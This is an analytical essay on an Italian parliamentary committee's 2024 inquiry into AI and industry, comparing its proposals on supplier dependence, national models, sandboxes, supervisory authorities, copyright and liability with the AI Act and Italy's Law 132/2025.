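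The Committee does not attribute this argument, but its most likely source is Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches the ethics of technology at the Pontifical Gregorian University. He testified on the last day of hearings, and Creatori di Futuro reported him making a similar point, that when the software running a supermarket's tills breaks, the supermarket turns into a warehouse.

His example involves ordinary software, so the problem is older than AI. How serious it is depends on what the firm uses the system for. A shop that loses its chatbot can write its own emails, but a factory may have to stop if its control system needs an online model. Firms can reduce the risk by keeping a manual fallback or making sure they can change supplier. The Fondazione per la Sostenibilità Digitale listed interoperability and portability, which make switching easier, among the features SMEs need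 from AI. The Committee reproduces most of that list in its pages on sustainability but does not use it when it discusses dependence.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services all had a commercial interest in what the Committee concluded about dependence on foreign suppliers, but the Committee doesn't report what they said about it. Giorgio Metta, scientific director of the Italian Institute of Technology, appeared before the industry and labour committees on 22 November 2023. In slides for the labour committee, Metta (2024) used the same €312 billion estimate as Microsoft, but called for national or European research and development and for taxes linked to productivity gains. His institute does such research, so he had an interest too, but his proposals would keep more of the gains in Italy.

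The Committee lists several remedies, which deal with different kinds of dependence.

A firm that has downloaded an open-source model can keep using it even if the developer closes its online service. The Committee calls these models free, but the firm still has to pay for computers and for people who can run them, and SMEs are short of both. The developer may also be foreign, as with Meta's Llama models, so support for open-source models did not necessarily mean support for Italian ones.

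The Committee expects a national model, trained in Italian and located in Italy, to bring security, cultural autonomy and control of data. It also expects a guarantee that the model will comply with all relevant rules, including those still being written, but no developer could give such a guarantee. Fastweb, a telecoms company that testified in February 2024, had already announced plans to build an Italian model and would have benefited from public support for the idea.

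Some witnesses wanted EU countries to build a "EuroGPT" together, a model that could produce text, images and other media, through an organisation like the European Space Agency. Pooling money makes sense given the sums involved. *Audizione presso la X Commissione* puts the expected public and private investment from an EU package at about €4 billion up to 2027, compared with €10 billion from Microsoft alone. But the way a space agency plans satellites years ahead may not suit a language model, which may be out of date within months of its release.

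**A national cloud.** UIL wanted data stored in Italy or at least in Europe, partly because authorities find it harder to enforce rules when data crosses borders. The Committee adds that if Italy has no purpose-built national cloud, it could use the cloud of a strategically important company. It does not name a company, but the description fits Leonardo, the state-controlled defence group, whose chief executive, Roberto Cingolani, was the only witness on 14 February 2024. Leonardo was already a shareholder in the company running a cloud for the Italian public sector.

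### What Italy has built since

Italy now has language models of its own. Sapienza University of Rome released the first Minerva models, trained from scratch on Italian and English text, in April 2024, the month the Committee approved its document. The researchers used a public supercomputer and worked within a programme financed by Italy's recovery plan (PNRR), which had therefore already paid for part of what the Committee was proposing. Fastweb followed in 2025 with MIIA. Both are far smaller than the leading commercial models. Italian firms can use them for simpler tasks, but not in place of everything they buy from American suppliers.

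The nearest equivalent to EuroGPT is OpenEuroLLM, a project that began in February 2025 to build open models for European languages. Its budget of €37.4 million is very small by industry standards, and it is a research consortium with no permanent agency behind it.

More money has gone into computing. In December 2024 the EU's supercomputing body chose Bologna for IT4LIA, an "AI factory" costing about €430 million. It is meant to give start-ups and SMEs access to supercomputers and technical help, which is close to another of the Committee's ideas, a free state-owned network for new companies. Law 132/2025 also allows up to €1 billion of public investment in companies working on AI and related technologies. That could help Italian suppliers grow, but it does not give ordinary SMEs an incentive to adopt AI.

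The public-sector cloud, Polo Strategico Nazionale, has operated since late 2022, but it serves public bodies and so does not meet the need the Committee described for firms. Some of its services run on technology from Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Italian model Minerva also depends on a foreign supplier, because the Italian supercomputer used to train it has chips from the American company Nvidia.

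## Legal opinions, the AI Act and the Italian law that followed

By the end of 2026, Italy had settled many of the legal questions raised in the inquiry. Law 132/2025 named the authorities that supervise AI and changed copyright law, and two decrees in autumn 2026 added rules on liability, inspections and testing. Several provisions resemble the Committee's proposals, but the main ones were already in the government's bill when the Committee approved its text. The Committee quoted a warning about the risks of highly capable AI but proposed almost nothing to address them.

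### How much regulation witnesses wanted

Confindustria warned against over-regulation. It preferred rules for particular uses of AI and thought a very detailed framework would soon be out of date. Perrucci told the Chamber of Deputies that regulation and industrial policy should not be treated as opposites, because firms need clear rules to adopt AI faster. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since the AI Act already bases most of its duties on how a system is used.

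The Committee welcomed the AI Act and called for simpler rules, but it also passed on proposals for a national authority, an Italian AI forum, a "control room" with unions and employers, and a publicly owned foundation or company to speed up innovation policy. It did not explain how these bodies would divide the work.

The Committee already knew the AI Act from the previous parliament, when it and the transport committee gave their opinion on the European Commission's proposal on 13 April 2022. The Commission replied that October. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, testified on 7 February 2024. He is a likely source for the Committee's explanation that the Act also binds non-EU companies that sell in the EU, though the Committee doesn't credit him.

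### The regulatory sandbox

The Committee called the regulatory sandbox the "most suitable model" for AI because the technology changes too fast for ordinary legislation. It also hoped a sandbox would attract companies and investment to Italy.

It describes the sandbox as a protected space where new firms can enter the market without immediate competition from established ones. In a sandbox under Article 57 of the AI Act, however, an authority supervises a firm for a limited time, under an agreed plan, while the firm develops and tests a new system. The authority explains how to comply and does not fine a firm that follows its guidance in good faith. The firm remains liable for harm to others, and its competitors can keep selling. Such supervision could still help a small company that is unsure whether its recruitment software meets the rules for high-risk systems.

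A.C. 1084, a bill that Giulio Centemero of the League tabled in April 2023, was closer to the Committee's idea. Camera dei deputati's *Disposizioni concernenti l'adozione di una disciplina temporanea per la sperimentazione* (2024), a research office briefing, explains how it would have worked:

1. The prime minister would issue regulations within six months, after consulting AgID, the Garante and the competition authority.
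2. Those three bodies would admit firms to trials in 11 sectors, from manufacturing and tourism to national security.
3. A trial would last up to 18 months, with a possible extension of 12.
4. Firms taking part would have lower capital requirements, simpler paperwork and faster authorisation, within set limits on their activity.

These terms closely follow the sandbox Italy created for financial technology in 2019. Lighter licensing and capital requirements help a payments start-up, but the bill would have offered much less to a firm whose software spots faulty machine parts, because such a firm usually needs neither a licence nor a minimum amount of capital. The research office also suggested requiring the trials to comply with the EU's AI rules and found that the time limits for investment services did not fit the general ones.

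The Committee wrote in April 2024 that Parliament had already begun discussing experimental rules. The Chamber did not schedule Centemero's bill until May, but the Senate was examining a bill by Lorenzo Basso of the Democratic Party with almost identical provisions. Neither bill became law in its own right, and Parliament instead dealt with sandboxes through the government's bill, which made AgID and ACN jointly responsible for them.

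Article 57 originally required every member state to have at least one sandbox operating by 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to move the deadline to 2 August 2027. Italy's detailed rules are in Legislative Decree 179/2026, which came into force on 23 October 2026, according to Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*. By early December they had applied for only six weeks, too short a time to show whether SMEs would benefit.

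The draft decree left the Garante out of sandbox projects that use personal data. In *Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*, the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione (2026), pointed out that Article 57 of the AI Act requires data protection authorities to take part in such projects.

### Who should supervise AI

The AI Act requires each member state to have at least one authority that supervises the market and one that oversees the bodies certifying AI systems. The Committee reported two options: creating an independent authority, or strengthening "existing independent authorities", meaning the Garante, ACN and AgID. The Committee called all three independent, but only the Garante is, and this is the most important difference between them. AgID and ACN are government agencies, and the prime minister appoints the head of ACN.

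Stanzione (2024), in *Memoria del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*, explained why the supervisor's independence from the government matters. AI can affect fundamental rights, which protect people even from decisions of an elected majority. A supervisor that depends on the government may hesitate to enforce those rights against it.

He then argued that the Garante should have the job. It already supervised automated decisions based on personal data, had acted against ChatGPT and the chatbot Replika, and had set up an AI unit in 2021. People would have a single authority to turn to whenever an AI system used their data, and Italy could apply the AI Act sooner and at lower cost. The EU's data protection bodies had recommended the same solution for all member states.

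Stanzione was seeking more power for his own institution, so his practical claims need more scrutiny than his argument for independence. Some of the work is also far from the Garante's expertise. An AI safety component in a lift, for example, can injure someone without processing any personal data.

Law 132/2025 chose the two agencies, AgID and ACN. Federica Meta (2026) reported in *AI, dal Cdm ok ai decreti* that the cabinet kept them in central roles when it first approved the implementing decrees in June 2026. According to Studio Cataldi, under the final arrangement AgID oversees the certifying bodies, while ACN supervises the market and is Italy's contact point for the EU. The Bank of Italy and the regulators for securities and insurance supervise high-risk AI in finance. The Garante is responsible for some of the most sensitive uses, including biometrics and justice.

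The government had little choice about the Garante's role, because the AI Act requires a data protection authority, or one with equivalent independence, for high-risk AI in law enforcement, border control, justice and elections. Supporters of the Italian model can reply to Stanzione that the model guarantees independence in these areas and uses ACN's technical skills elsewhere. But ACN also supervises software that ranks job applicants, which can discriminate, so his argument applies there too. The model is also more complicated than the one he wanted. A bank that uses AI to assess borrowers must deal with the Bank of Italy under the AI Act and with the Garante under data protection law.

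The draft decree provided no new money for any of this. In July 2026, Stanzione warned that the lack of funding could seriously weaken supervision, and described a "dramatic" gap between the Garante's staff and its growing duties. That gap supports his request for funds but also casts doubt on his 2024 claim that the Garante could take over the whole task quickly and cheaply.

### Copyright, web scraping and personal data

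The music federation FIMI, the film association ANICA and EGAIR, a European guild that campaigns for AI regulation, represented the creative industries. The Committee reports complaints that developers had used research exceptions in American law to exploit creative works without their authors' consent, especially in the visual arts. These complaints probably came from EGAIR, which wants developers to get artists' explicit consent. The text is more positive about music, where it presents AI as the latest in a long line of creative tools.

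The Committee asks for rules on web scraping, the automated collection of material from websites. It discusses scraping under intellectual property but defines it as the mass collection of personal data, which is a separate legal problem. Copying a painting from a gallery's website can infringe copyright even if no personal data is involved. Collecting forum posts about people's illnesses raises privacy questions, whoever owns the copyright.

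The Committee's clearest proposal on copyright is to protect works generated with the help of AI because they begin with human creativity. This would not help illustrators whose pictures developers used for training, and it could strengthen the position of AI-assisted works that compete with theirs. Confindustria had told the Committee that there was no obvious answer to who owns AI output, and that any solution should be at least European.

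Article 25 of Law 132/2025 protects works created with the aid of AI only if they result from the author's own intellectual work. Typing a short prompt may not be enough, so courts will have to decide how much a person must contribute.

For training, the same article refers to existing exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. Research organisations may mine works they can lawfully access, and so may other developers unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the rights. Article 26 adds criminal penalties for mining that breaks these rules. An illustrator who wants to keep her work out of commercial training must therefore opt out, whereas EGAIR wanted developers to ask first.

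On privacy, the Committee copied almost word for word Stanzione's statement that data protection principles had already become decisive in regulating algorithms. It also reported a call for new European policies on "privacy by design", meaning that developers should build privacy into a product from the start. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required this since 2018.

In May 2024, the Garante published guidance for website operators on how to limit scraping. It suggested placing material behind a login, banning scraping in the terms of use, monitoring traffic and blocking known bots. These measures are voluntary, and site operators, many of them small businesses, have to do the work themselves.

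The law also requires parental consent before children under 14 can use AI (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025). Stanzione had told the Committee about the Garante's efforts to keep children of that age away from unsuitable chatbot content. Italian privacy law already set the age of digital consent at 14, so the limit need not have come from his testimony.

### Liability and certification

The Committee divides responsibility between the firm that supplies an AI system and the firm that uses it. The supplier has to explain how the system works and what its limits are, and is responsible if that information is wrong. The user is responsible for using the system as instructed and needs enough expertise to notice and correct unexpected results.

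This division works badly when the instructions are accurate, the user follows them and the system still fails. The Committee seems to leave the loss with the user. A small manufacturer whose inspection software passes a defective part would have to pay, although it is probably less able than the supplier to find the fault.

The AI Act sets safety duties but does not set out who must compensate victims. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make compensation claims easier, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Italy has since adopted a similar idea in Legislative Decree 160/2026, which applies from 30 September 2026. According to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026), the decree presumes a causal link between a breach of the rules and the damage. Victims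 normally have to prove that link, which is very difficult when they cannot see how a system reached its result.

The Committee also wanted reliable certification that would allow AI systems to be explained and validated. The AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems, so the Committee's description of it as a system for certifying products that use AI is too broad. For most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, developers assess their own systems, and the software a firm buys may not have been tested by an outside body. The EU deal of May 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027.

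### Human control and highly capable systems

The Committee wants people to keep control of AI in medicine, justice and the military. Law 132/2025 covers the first two. Doctors may use AI for support but must make the decisions themselves, and patients have a right to know that AI is in use, as the doctors' federation FNOMCeO (2025) told its members. Only judges may interpret the law, assess the evidence and make rulings. Neither Law 132/2025 nor the AI Act provides the safeguard the Committee wanted for the military. The Italian law excludes the armed forces' national security activities, although they must still respect constitutional rights, and the AI Act excludes military systems.

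The Committee thought that firms should be able to justify workplace decisions such as refusing someone a promotion. The draft of Decree 179/2026 banned certain employment decisions based solely on automated processing. Stanzione suggested to the Chamber's industry and transport committees that the ban could also cover evaluations of workers, which can also affect their careers.

The Committee's most unusual proposal is an automatic "ethical-legal audit", with "deontic algorithms" built into machine learning systems. Deontic logic formally expresses what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Software can check a precise rule, such as a ban on lenders using an applicant's sex in their decisions, but people have to agree on what fairness requires before it can check whether a difference in approval rates between men and women is unfair. Giovanni Sartor, a professor of legal informatics at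 Bologna who testified on 20 February 2024, works on formal models of law, but nothing in the text links the idea to him.

The next part of the passage, on moral responsibility and machines without awareness, is unclear because a word seems to be missing from the text the Chamber of Deputies printed. The Committee probably meant that such machines cannot bear moral responsibility.

Early in its conclusions, the Committee quotes a warning that it attributes to Sam Altman, which says future AI models could benefit all humanity but also carry increasingly severe risks. The wording matches OpenAI's October 2023 announcement of a team to prepare for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that copies itself. The Committee mentions cyberattacks elsewhere but not the other two dangers. It uses the quotation to support a general remark about balancing opportunities and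 risks.

The inquiry's report does not discuss how to test the most powerful models before release, what developers should do if a test reveals a dangerous ability, or whether people could lose control of such systems. Its summary of the AI Act also omits the special duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose developers must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. An inquiry into industry did not need to cover these subjects fully, but firms were already building products on such models. Three weeks later, the Chamber's briefing on Centemero's bill did mention that particularly powerful models could pose systemic risks.

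The text ends with Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning against letting a machine decide our conduct before we have studied the laws governing its behaviour. The Committee concludes that politicians must define the requirements for such systems, but it defines none for highly capable ones. Wiener's warning would be a good argument for testing them before use.

### From the government's bill to Law 132/2025

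The government presented its bill to the Senate in May 2024. In August, Garante Privacy (2024) gave its opinion, which suggested, among other drafting changes, linking the definition of "data" to the EU's Data Act to keep the two consistent. The Senate approved the bill on 20 March 2025, and the Chamber's industry and transport committees then examined it jointly. Witnesses included Stanzione (2025) and the unions. The Chamber amended the bill, so it returned to the Senate, which gave final approval on 17 September, as recorded in Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico* (2025). The law took effect on 10 October.

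The Italian law left much of the detail to the government, which had 12 months to issue decrees. In August 2026, the cabinet was still dealing with the AI rules on training and facial recognition (Licata, 2026, *L'Italia si adegua all'AI Act sulla formazione e investe in data center*). Decree 179/2026 is dated 7 October, three days before the 12 months ended. It covers supervision, training, work and trade secrets, and extends trade secret protection to components used to train algorithms.

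On five subjects, the law is close enough to the concluding document to raise the question of influence:

| Subject | Concluding document, April 2024 | Law 132/2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities | A new independent body, or more powers for the Garante, ACN and AgID | AgID and ACN, with roles for financial regulators and the Garante |
| Sandbox | Protected entry to the market | Testing spaces managed by AgID and ACN |
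| Copyright | Protection for works generated with AI's help | Protection if the work results from the author's intellectual effort |
| Health | AI platform for local care run by AGENAS, the agency for regional health services | AI platform for local care run by AGENAS |
| Work | Permanent forum with government, unions and employers | Observatory at the Ministry of Labour |

The bill that the cabinet approved the day before the Committee's vote already contained the core of all five provisions, so the concluding document cannot be their source. The government may have followed the hearings, which had ended two months earlier, but the similarities alone don't prove it.

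The AGENAS platform is the closest match and the easiest to explain. The agency had been planning it since 2022 as part of Italy's recovery plan, so the Committee and the government could both have taken the idea from that work.

The Committee had a more direct chance to influence the law during the joint examination in 2025. The Senate's version required AI systems for public use to run on servers in Italy, in line with the Committee's wish for a national model located in the country, but the Chamber removed the requirement.
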